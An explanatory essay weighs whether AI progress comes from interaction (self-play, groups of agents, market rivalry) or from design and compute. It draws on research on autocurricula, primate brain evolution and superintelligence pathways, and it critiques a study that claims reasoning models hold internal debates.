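# Does interaction among agents, developers and users drive AI progress, or does design?

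## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown more capable each year, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit interaction: learning programs compete in training, AI systems work in groups, companies race one another, and customers choose among products. Others credit deliberate design and a growing supply of computing power. If design determines what an AI system becomes, people who want safe systems should work mainly on how developers build each one, but if interaction does, they should work at least as hard on the rules for how systems deal with each other and how companies do.

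### How developers build an AI system

Most of the systems in this dispute are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes how they are made. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text and other material. In pretraining, they expose a neural network (a web of simple calculating units) to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units after each mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a model that has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to any particular task.

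Post-training then prepares the model for use. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or an automatic check scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely if the score was high. Developers have used this method to train models that write a chain of thought before they answer, a text for their own use that breaks the problem into steps.

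An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and pursues a goal over several steps. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to a memory and tools such as a web browser, and adding software that lets it act, check the result and act again. A chess program is also an agent, though it contains no language model.

Until recently, most gains in AI came from larger models, more data and more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) in pretraining. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. This shift makes the question about interaction more relevant, because a model in pretraining mostly works through a fixed body of text, whereas in post-training and in use it can interact with other agents.

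### Where interaction can enter

A learner can face other learners during training. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine someone playing the board game Go alone, placing black stones on an empty board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once the player finds it, there is nothing more to learn. With a second player whose white stones get in the way, it becomes a game that has occupied people for thousands of years. A program can get such an opponent through self-play, which means training against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent stays close to the learner's level, and each improvement by one side gives the other a new problem to solve. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

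Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Such games have equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If your opponent picks each move with probability 1/3, any move you make earns (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0 on average, so you can't gain by changing your strategy. If you play the same way, your opponent can't gain by changing either, so the two of you are in equilibrium.

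Two agents learning to play rock-paper-scissors may never settle into an equilibrium. If one plays rock too often, the other learns to play paper. The first then switches to scissors, the second to rock, and the cycle can continue forever. Leibo and colleagues use this game to show that interaction can produce endless change in which nothing accumulates. In games with few possible strategies, they expect competing learners to approach an equilibrium. Chess and Go have so many possible strategies that self-play does seem to keep finding new ones. Evidence of progress must therefore show that agents gain new abilities as they adapt to one another.

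After training, several agents can divide a task, check one another's work or argue about the answer. The idea that intelligence might consist of such exchanges is much older than language models. Minsky (1977), in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, described the mind as an organised society of very simple communicating agents, a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert. He set it out at length in *The Society of Mind* (1986), whose *Prologue* opens with a plan to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". Minsky's agents are far smaller than the ones defined above, closer to a single routine in a program than to a system that pursues a goal. He thought they had to join "in certain very special ways" to produce a mind, and he credited evolution with those ways in humans. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence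 explosion*, apply a version of the idea to a single model. They claim that a reasoning model's chain of thought works as a debate among several simulated perspectives.

Developers, users and markets also interact. Companies watch one another's releases, customers switch products, and investors follow the customers. Developers often gather feedback from users after release and change their systems in response. The parties to this interaction are mostly people and firms, and AI systems are the products they make, buy and abandon.

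Evidence about one of these settings does not carry over to the others. Even if self-play is the best way to train a Go program, a committee of chatbots may do no better than one chatbot, and rivalry among companies may change little besides release dates.

### Design, and the compute that both sides claim

Design means what developers decide on purpose: the network's architecture, the data, the training objective, the computing budget, and when and to whom they release the result. Compute still deserves separate treatment, because what a budget buys depends on much that no AI developer decides.

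In *From AGI to ASI*, a study of how AI might develop beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the growth of compute into three factors. Better chip manufacturing has multiplied the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly threefold each year, which has the same effect as adding machines. Genewein and colleagues round the product of the three, 11.25, down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute" and warn that each factor is uncertain.

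Algorithms are plainly the work of AI designers, but cheaper chips come largely from another industry. Spending on hardware could count as design, if a company buys more because its own plans call for it, or as interaction, if it buys more because it fears that a rival will. Evidence that compute drove a particular advance therefore doesn't by itself show that design did.

Compute is also hard to separate from interaction, because the two often come together. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. People who think scale matters most can cite this essay, but Sutton also counted learning by self-play among the ways to use massive computation. Someone who favours interaction can argue that compute is wasted without a supply of new problems, since the lone Go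 player would still line the edge of the board after a thousand times more practice.Fans of compute can reply that self-play is only one of several ways to turn computation into skill, so the credit belongs to compute. Go alone cannot settle this, and the useful cases are those in which developers could have spent the same compute with or without interaction.

### A test with fixed inputs

Hence the test: hold compute, data and human effort fixed, remove the interaction, and see what is lost.

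A hypothetical case shows why each of the fixed inputs matters. A company builds a team of five agents, all running the same language model, that discuss every problem before they answer. The team solves 72 out of 100 problems and a single agent solves 60, so the company credits the discussion with the extra 12. But the team also uses five times as much compute, and an engineer spent two weeks improving its instructions. The company then has five copies of the model answer separately and takes the majority answer, which involves no interaction but uses as much compute as the discussion if the answers are long enough. The copies solve 68 problems, and 70 after two weeks of the same work on their instructions. All the agents had the same documents, so data don't explain any of the difference. Of the 12 extra problems, compute accounts for 8, the engineer's work for 2 and the discussion for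 2, though a difference of 2 on only 100 problems could easily be luck.

If the separate copies had stayed at 60 however much compute they used, the discussion would have accounted for the whole gain of 12. Real evidence on this point is still thin, and Genewein and colleagues call it unclear whether adding agents uses compute more or less efficiently than enlarging a single model.

Removing interaction from training means replacing the opponent that learns with one that stays the same, or with exercises that people write. The main input to measure is then human effort. Leibo and colleagues argue that writing enough good exercises has become a bottleneck, which they call the "problem problem". If they are right, a solitary learner might match self-play only after engineers have spent years writing exercises for it, and comparing only the final scores would miss most of what interaction contributed.

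The test is much weaker for developers and markets. Nobody can rerun the last decade with only one AI company, so researchers have to rely on comparisons, such as what firms did before and after a rival's launch. Holding compute fixed would also hide the effect being studied if rivalry speeds up AI mainly by pushing companies to spend more on chips. Researchers instead have to ask how much compute, data and labour developers would have committed without their rivals.

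"What is lost" also depends on how intelligence is measured. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish researchers who treat intelligence as a single capacity, measurable across all systems, from researchers who see many capacities, each tied to its setting, that no common scale can rank. When larger models do steadily better at many tasks, the first group can see general intelligence approaching, while the second can see only success at particular tests. A pluralist might object to the invented case above that 100 exam problems are the wrong test of a team. That objection is fair if the pluralist also names a task on which the team ought to win, since otherwise no result could count against the team.

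### What remains in dispute

The choice between interaction and design is partly a false one, because people design the conditions under which agents interact. In self-play, developers choose the game, the reward and the pool of opponents, and these choices determine whether the agents improve. A learner that forgets how to beat its older versions can end up cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leibo and colleagues report that successful methods therefore train the learner against as many and as varied older versions as possible. Evans and colleagues, who hold that intelligence is thoroughly social, want brainstorming and constructive conflict among agents to be "not accidental emergent properties but designed features". Design also depends on interaction. Evans and colleagues describe language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social thinking,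 and if so, even a model that never meets another agent depends a good deal on interaction among people.

Both sides can accept this and still disagree about who or what determines the outcome. The developers of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play, chose the learning method and the reward for winning, but they did not choose its openings. In training, the program rediscovered several standard sequences that human experts play, and later dropped some of them for new variations. The two sides can disagree about whether the developers or the games determined those openings.

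Repeating the process is a better test of what drives an outcome than asking whether the outcome was a surprise, since people can determine an outcome without foreseeing it. If developers run the interaction again with the same design and get a very different result, the design did not determine the result. If they change the design and the result moves in the direction they wanted, they control it, however many agents took part. If quite different designs all lead to the same result, something other than the designers' choices is determining it. That may be competition, or it may be the task itself. For example, strong Go players could converge on similar openings simply because those openings are good.

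There are four competing views. The first is that learners need other learners, because only opponents and partners that are also improving can keep supplying new problems. The second is broader: intelligence belongs to groups, so more capable AI will come more from better-organised societies of people and agents than from one enormous model. The third, held by those who look at companies and customers, is that competition and selection determine how AI develops, whatever any single developer intends. The fourth opposes the other three and holds that design and compute drive progress, while interaction is a tool that developers use only when it helps.

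## The view that learners need other learners

On this view, interaction in training matters because a learner stops improving once its surroundings stop presenting new problems. Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to many different complex environments. If they are right, a solitary learner can become more intelligent only as long as someone keeps supplying environments that it hasn't mastered. In AI research, engineers have to build those environments, and building a virtual world takes about as much work as designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this difficulty the "problem problem".

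Leibo and colleagues propose that in nature, where no engineer sets the problems, living things set them for one another. For example, early photosynthesising organisms released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and later organisms had to cope with it or came to depend on it. Go players do the same on a small scale, since each stone one player places changes the problem the other faces.

### How one learner's progress becomes another's problem

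Leibo and colleagues split what an agent learns into strategy, a high-level choice such as whether to attack or defend, and implementation, the sequence of small actions that carries the strategy out. A football team can decide in a minute to defend against long passes, but it may need months to learn to do it well. When an opponent changes strategy, the agent's best reply changes too, and the agent has to learn the new skills needed to carry it out.

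Learners in reinforcement learning have long faced a choice between exploiting, which means repeating the best behaviour they know, and exploring, which means trying something that will probably go worse. A learner that only exploits can get stuck with a behaviour that is better than any small variation on it but far from the best available. Random exploration rarely helps, because complex, useful behaviours almost never arise by chance.

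Other learners can lead an agent to explore without giving up reward to do so, which Leibo and colleagues call exploration by exploitation. For example, a simulated predator might catch its prey by running straight at them. While that works, the predator has no reason to do anything else. Once the prey learn to dodge, running straight at them brings less reward, and the ordinary search for reward pushes the predator towards something new, such as cutting off escape routes.

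### When best replies go in circles and when they add up

Learning from another learner can stop producing anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other's current move have learned all three moves after three steps. They then repeat the same cycle, so after 300 steps they have learned each move 100 times.

In an invented game, each player names a whole number from 1 to 100, and the higher number wins. Both players start at 1, and neither can try a number more than one above the highest it has mastered. One player learns to name 2, which beats 1. The other then learns 2 to draw, and 3 to win. The best replies keep rising in this way, and each new number beats all the earlier ones, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another.

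A fixed opponent would prevent this. A player facing an opponent that always names 2 learns to name 3 and has no reason to go further. If the opponent always names 100, a beginner loses with both 1 and 2, so the results give it no reason to prefer 2. The same would probably happen in real games. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that an untrained program that played only against a grandmaster would never win, so it would have no reward to learn from.

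The number game still ends at 100, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that two-player zero-sum games in general run out of novelty. Beginners can keep finding strategies that beat their earlier ones. As players get better, the strategies worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Leibo and colleagues think that autocurricula occur throughout animal evolution, but that only humans avoided cycling through the same strategies, thanks to an exceptionally long cultural memory. A group that remembers how its rivals beat an old strategy has less reason to return to it. But memory alone doesn't produce new strategies. Someone who remembers all three moves in rock-paper-scissors can stop cycling by playing each a third of the time, but they can do no better than that.

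### Why solving one social dilemma creates another

In Leibo and colleagues' terms, a rival is an exogenous challenge because it comes from outside whatever has to adapt. Groups also face endogenous challenges, which come from their own members. A body faces one when its cells turn cancerous, and an insect colony when its workers start to reproduce for themselves. Human groups face social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

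Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 10 coins but does 20 coins' worth of damage to the grass, which costs each herder 2. The owner gains 10 − 2 = 8 coins. If all ten add a cow, each earns 10 coins and loses 20. No herder can prevent this alone, because a herder who doesn't add a cow gives up 8 coins and saves the others only 2 each.

The herders can escape their dilemma by setting up an institution, a system of rules, roles or norms that changes individuals' incentives. A fine of 15 coins for each extra cow turns the gain of 8 into a loss of 7. But someone has to watch the pasture to enforce the fine. Suppose each coin spent on a watchman prevents 5 coins' worth of damage, or half a coin per herder. A herder who pays a coin gets only half a coin back, so each would rather let the others pay, even though each would get back 5 coins for every 1 if they all paid.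 This is a second social dilemma with the same structure as the first. The herders could fine those who don't pay, but someone would have to enforce that fine too. Leibo and colleagues call this the "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas, and they think it can drive a group to build ever more elaborate institutions.

Some published models avoid the regress. Punishment may take little effort where cheating is easy to spot, as it is on farmland. Many people may share the burden of punishing, or a bad reputation from one activity may hurt a cheat in others. Leibo and colleagues reply that monitoring often takes a lot of effort, that coordinating a punishment takes effort too, and that cheats can fake a reputation. These objections seem right, but they don't show that the regress continues for long. If each layer of enforcement takes much less effort than the one below, the herders can stop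 after two or three and put up with a little cheating. Leibo and colleagues list how to state the property formally and test it experimentally as open questions.

They saw only "hints" of such institutions among artificial agents. In one experiment, some agents learned to punish others that took too much from a shared resource, but their designers had built in a dislike of unequal outcomes.

### From absorbing data to producing it

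Language models learned a great deal from text without anyone building them a virtual world, so the shortage of environments looked less pressing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who include Leibo, respond that the bottleneck has moved, because AI systems now absorb data well but will lack new data. For example, a program that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, an optics experiment that helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result.

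Reinforcement learners produce their own data, but in a small, unchanging world they settle into repeating the same actions. Language models can also train on their own output, but doing so naively removes rare cases, so each new model learns from a narrower range of examples than the last. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want innovation that compounds, where using each discovery makes the next one possible, and they look for it in how living things interact.

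Some animals simply live close together, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call collective living. In crowded conditions, individuals benefit from finding food the others have missed, and arms races keep opponents well matched, as when faster cheetahs lead to faster prey. But competition often prevents the animals from reaching cooperative solutions.

Other animals know one another as individuals and form social relationships. They can return favours, which gives cheats a chance to accept favours without returning them. It then becomes useful to detect cheats, and so for cheats to evade detection. Animals can also copy one another's inventions. But if inventing takes a lot of effort, copiers do better than inventors, and eventually there is little new to copy.

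Occasionally a group becomes so integrated that natural selection acts on it as a unit, as happened when single cells formed bodies. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition. The larger unit coordinates its members by controlling what they experience, and can divide labour among them. Clever members are a danger to the unit, and members tend to become simpler during the transition. Some castes of social insects, for example, have smaller brains.

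Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues treat human culture as a partial exception. Language and teaching let knowledge accumulate over generations without having to fit into any one brain, a process known as cumulative culture. People specialise, but they also move between overlapping groups, so no group has absorbed its members the way a body absorbs its cells.

Since each mechanism tends to stall, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose to combine them. They admit that each has had only partial success in AI, and at the time of writing they knew of no multi-agent algorithm that had achieved compounding innovation. They don't expect such innovation to emerge unaided. They would let the alignment of incentives among agents emerge, while engineers might build in curiosity, for example, or a module for learning from others. They thus concede a good deal to design, and the combination might still stall as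 its parts have.

*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that follows an expert through a simulated world and remembers what the expert showed it. The agent can pick up a new behaviour from a single human demonstration, though its training included no human data. Gemp and colleagues hope that later "generations" of such agents will become more intelligent by passing on what they know. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are more cautious about imitation because an agent can copy only a behaviour that already exists, which means something else has to produce the discoveries that cultural transmission could preserve.

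### Did rivalry make humans intelligent?

Supporters of this view rely heavily on biology because they have no artificial system to point to. Leibo and colleagues cite Nicholas Humphrey's 1976 theory that human intelligence evolved mainly because individuals had to manipulate one another to climb a dominance hierarchy. In this theory, as companions became cleverer, individuals gained more from becoming cleverer still. This process would be an autocurriculum, and increases in brain size would be evidence of it.

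Robin Dunbar found evidence for this social brain hypothesis in the 1990s by comparing the size of the neocortex, a brain region associated with learning and memory, relative to the rest of the brain across primate species. Species that lived in larger groups had relatively larger neocortices, while the share of fruit in the diet made no visible difference. Later results were less consistent. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien recalls finding one study in which monogamous species had the largest brains and another in which the largest brains belonged to species where several males and several females live and mate together. Researchers presented both results as support for the hypothesis, but if it fits either result, neither supports it much.

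DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, repeated the comparison with many more species, controlling for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. DeCasien suggests that fruit takes more intelligence to find and extract than leaves, and supplies more energy for a large brain.

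Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that the usual statistical methods assume a species adapts instantly to a new way of life. They estimated the speed of adaptation instead, using 128 species where DeCasien used 144, and found larger brains in species with more complex social lives and smaller brains in leaf-eaters. Body mass alone explains about 80% of the variation in brain size. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the rest, or roughly 6% of the total. They also suspect that leaf-eaters have small brains because leaves take a lot of energy to digest, in which case the effect of diet would be weak evidence about clever foraging.

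The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that social behaviour correlates with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Neither correlation establishes a cause, because big brains may allow animals to live in large groups rather than the other way round.

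González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a causal model in which a brain uses energy and learns skills that bring energy in. An individual may face nature alone or with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair. They tried every mix of these challenges. The mix that came closest to producing human-sized brains and bodies had 60% solitary challenges against nature, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals.

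The percentages describe the challenges individuals face, so they don't mean that social life deserves 40% of the credit. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because a partner's skill can replace one's own. Competition between individuals enlarged brains under some conditions, but it left them too large, and bodies too small, to match modern humans. Moderately frequent competition could even stop brains from growing at all, because clever rivals made food so hard to win that individuals did better to reproduce early than to invest in a brain. Competition can therefore lead both sides to stop investing in brains, which is a serious problem for the view that rivalry alone produces intelligence.

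González-Forero and Gardner call their model "an illustrative starting point". It includes only females, and skill helps them only by bringing in energy, so the model would miss the benefit if Humphrey's social climbers gained mates and not food. In a later version, described in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) found that brains grew because of a genetic link with ovarian follicles that mature late in development, so that a large brain was a by-product of selection for fertility. Because these closely related models differ on what natural selection favoured, none of them can settle the question, but they do cast doubt on the claim that rivalry was the main cause.

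Both models support culture more than rivalry as an explanation for large brains, and other people matter in them mostly as a source of skills. González-Forero and Gardner obtained human-sized brains only when additional skills kept bringing large benefits as young individuals learned more, and they suggest that learning from other people may have made this possible. The later model produces large brains when life is ecologically hard and, it seems, when culture accumulates.

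Leibo and colleagues add that culture and population can help each other grow. Useful inventions let more people survive, and larger populations are less likely to lose an invention by accident, an idea they take from Joseph Henrich's 2004 work on Tasmania. If each expert in a craft has a 20% chance of dying before teaching anyone, a craft with one expert per generation has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of lasting ten generations. With five independent experts per generation, the chance of losing the craft in any one generation is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and its chance of lasting all ten is 99.7%.

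Anthropologists dispute how much population size matters. The calculation above gives one reason for doubt, since a thousand more experts would add almost nothing to the protection that a handful provides. It would matter more whether the experts have pupils and whether one epidemic could kill them all. The feedback loop is also hard to test. If culture makes populations grow and large populations preserve culture, population and culture will rise together whichever effect is stronger.

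On balance, the biological evidence is stronger for learning from others than for competing with them. This is a problem for the view that learners need other learners in training, because a language model acquires much of human culture from text without interacting with another learner. Supporters of design can therefore cite how humans learn from others as evidence for their own view. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues would reply that people had to produce the text first, and that AI systems that have absorbed it will need some way to add to it.

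## The view that intelligence belongs to groups

A broader view also starts from human culture and holds that intelligence belongs to groups more than to individuals. Here interaction mostly means trained agents and people working together at run time. Evans and colleagues expect this interaction to produce the next leap in AI. They expect AI to grow more the way a city does, and they reject the older idea of a "singularity", in which one machine improves itself until it is far more intelligent than everyone else.

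### Why earlier leaps might have been social

Evans and colleagues argue from history that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit that could think, not from better individual brains. They begin with larger primate groups and the cumulative culture that language made possible. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was".

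Evans and colleagues argue that language models continue this sequence because they learn from the record of what people have told one another. The next step, in their view, is to organise such models and people into larger groups. One person might direct many agents, or one AI system might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could set up a smaller group of its own. They see an early sign of this future in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

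The claim that primate intelligence grew with group size, and not with the difficulty of the habitat, is the weakest part of this history because studies of brain size disagree about it. The claim about writing and bureaucracy is much stronger, since states with written accounts did things that no scribe could do alone.

Even so, people may have improved their institutions because they had no way to improve their brains. Genewein and colleagues point out that human genes change slowly, so culture did more than genetic change to raise human abilities in the recent past. AI systems' code can change quickly, so better individual designs could matter much more for AI than better brains have mattered since our species appeared. If so, human history is a poor guide to whether the next large advance in AI will come from social interaction.

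The scribe example also fits badly with Evans and colleagues' own view of intelligence. They deny that intelligence is a single quantity, as do the pluralists whom Oldenburg and colleagues describe, yet calling the accounting system "more intelligent than he was" ranks it and the scribe on one scale. Evans and colleagues could instead say only that the system did a job the scribe couldn't do, but so did an ox cart, and nobody calls an ox cart intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about pluralism in general, that the word "intelligence" no longer distinguishes anything if it covers every successful way of coping.

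The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which avoids this difficulty. By this definition, a group is more intelligent than its members if it achieves more across many environments than any of them would alone. The definition applies only to groups that act as agents, and some crowds don't.

### Groups as one of four pathways

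Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, give a more cautious version of the group view. They informally describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and groups of agents are only one of their four pathways to it from human-level AI. Developers could also keep scaling up compute, data and models, or find a fundamentally different kind of algorithm. AI systems could also speed up the research that produces better AI systems. All four pathways may advance at once, and progress on one may help the others. Only scaling has a record that can be used to fit a forecast, and Genewein and colleagues call the way new abilities emerge from many interacting agents "poorly understood".

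They borrow the idea of a group agent from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A group agent can have beliefs and goals that differ from its members' own. Suppose a committee of three will approve a drug only if it is both safe and effective. One member thinks it is both, one thinks it is safe but useless, and one thinks it works but is dangerous. If they vote on each question separately, the committee concludes by two to one each time that the drug is safe and that it works. It therefore approves the drug, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. A direct vote on approval would have rejected the drug, so whoever chooses the voting rule has a good deal of control over what the group "believes".

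Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated company could be such an agent. It could split up problems that exceed one model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. It might also need fewer layers of management, because an AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee, whereas a human one can't and relies on managers' summaries. Developers might design such an organisation. Agents might also trade with one another, using auctions and prices to assign each task to whichever agent does it best, without anyone planning the overall result.

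Genewein and colleagues cite the engineer Eric Drexler for an earlier form of the market version. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed that general AI might arrive as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task. To develop a drug, for example, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and another plan the trial. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could eventually cover any task that a single general agent could do, without containing such an agent.

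Drexler located general intelligence in a collection of services seven years before Evans and colleagues located it in a group. But the services in his model don't have to argue with one another or play social roles. They can pass on their results, and engineers can decide which service calls which. His model supports the claim that superintelligence need not be one giant mind, but it gives little support to the claim that intelligence is social.

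### Do copies of one model gain anything from grouping?

Genewein and colleagues say that human organisations benefit mainly from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Many copies of one AI model can work in parallel, but the researchers leave open whether copies can also gain what people gain from their differences.

Differences matter because advisers who make different mistakes can outvote each other's errors. Three advisers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a client follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than one adviser alone. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Giving them different instructions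 may help, but Genewein and colleagues describe much of today's specialisation as superficial, because it often consists of different prompts to the same generalist model.

Discussion could make the overlap worse. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), agents stood in for the members of real human groups and discussed the same kind of problem. The agents converged more than the people had, and when they agreed almost completely, they were mostly wrong. This evidence comes from one task, and people in groups also talk one another into mistakes, but it suggests that agreement among such agents is a poor sign that they are right.

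Groups could also improve step by step. When members specialise, the group's existing work takes less effort, and the group can use the effort saved to add members and specialities. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every physics book at hand. They are unsure how far this applies to AI. One reason for doubt is that a person who studies physics has less time to learn farming, whereas a single large model can learn a lot about both.

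The group pathway also overlaps with scaling. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence, even if no single system exceeded human level. Supporters of the group view could cite this outcome as evidence, but if the systems mostly worked in parallel with little interaction, the gain would come from the compute used to run them.

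### The debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues also see a society in the chain of thought of a single reasoning model. The main evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas both worked on. Kim and colleagues argue that reasoning models do well partly because of the debate within their chains of thought, and not only because those chains are longer.

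Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and following instructions to six models. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and the other four were instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. Each reasoning model shared a base model with one of these four. Instruction-tuned models don't normally write out their reasoning, so the researchers had to prompt them to do it, as the LessWrong post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out.

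Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four behaviours in each chain of thought: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and reconciliations. Kim and colleagues compared the models on the same problems and adjusted for the length of the text. Repeated questions and answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought than in those of its relative, DeepSeek-V3. The gap was 21.3 points for shifts of perspective and 19.1 for reconciliations. QwQ-32B exceeded its own relative by 29 to 46 points on all four behaviours. The instruction-tuned models showed little of this behaviour whether they had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of a network's connections) or 671 billion. Reasoning models therefore write differently, and neither the length of the text nor the size of the model seems to explain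 the difference.

The same judge also decided how many voices each text contained and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each. It found five in DeepSeek-R1's answer to a chemistry problem, among them a sceptical checker and an expert at recalling similar reactions. The judge found seven when the model rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire".

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 public debates after removing the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. The test shows that the judge can tell speakers apart, but because every debate had at least two, it doesn't show that the judge would find only one voice in the notes of somebody thinking alone.

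The judge may mistake self-correction for a change of perspective. Its instructions list words such as "wait", "but" and "actually", as well as a change from calculating to checking, as possible signs of a new perspective, and tell it to treat each such shift as a boundary between perspectives. A student working alone who writes "wait, I forgot the minus sign" could therefore be counted as two perspectives. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of reasoning models' behaviour, counts "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. Both labels fit the same sentence, so counting these words can't show whether a model is holding a debate or checking its work.

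Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the reasoning models' 26-percentage-point advantage in accuracy is due to social behaviour. They attribute 7 points to conversation and social roles, and 1 more to social behaviour that led to strategies such as checking and backtracking. Those strategies had no detectable effect of their own. That could mean that conversation is what matters, or that the judge's counts of "conflict" and "backtracking" overlap too much to separate statistically. Another 6 points come from something other than the behaviours the judge measured, and the listed parts add up to only 14 of the 26 points. Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage", but these figures are correlations and don't support so strong a claim.

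### Strengthening a single feature

To test for a cause, Kim and colleagues changed what happens inside a model as it writes. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on the larger model's outputs.

As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that affects the next word. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild such a list by adding together a few patterns from a large stock. Researchers call these patterns features, and this autoencoder had 32,768 of them. Researchers work out what a feature represents by collecting passages in which it is active and looking for what they have in common.

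Kim and colleagues chose a feature that is active on words such as "Oh!". A language model summarised it as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. About 66% of the passages where it was active were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of the features.

They then steered the model, which means that they added the feature's pattern to the list of numbers each time the model produced a piece of text. The formula is

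h′ = h + s × d,

where h is the original list, d is the pattern and s is the strength of the steering. If the list were only (3, 5) and the pattern (1, 0), a strength of 10 would produce (13, 5). A negative strength pushes the model away from the feature.

The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles without steering, 54.8% at a steering strength of 10, and 23.8% at −10. The judge also found more of all four conversational behaviours when Kim and colleagues strengthened the feature, and less when they steered against it.

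Steering might help whichever feature is chosen, so Kim and colleagues also tried 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, on 16 puzzles each. The conversational features raised accuracy by about 4 points more than the others. This is some evidence that conversation matters, but the surprise feature alone raised accuracy by almost 28 points, so conversational features in general don't share most of its effect. The two random groups also differed in that only the conversational features had to be active near the start of a sentence. A feature that affects how sentences begin may have more influence on what the model does next, even if it has nothing to do with conversation.

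Steering the model toward "Oh!" could work simply by making it recheck its work. At full strength, steering added nearly six checks of the answer per puzzle, along with more backtracking. However, in Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking, backtracking and two similar strategies accounted for only 0.066 of a total effect of 0.294, or 22%. They think the rest came from better exploration of possible solutions, but the analysis shows only that the counts of those four strategies don't account for it. The rest might have come from conversation, or just from writing more.

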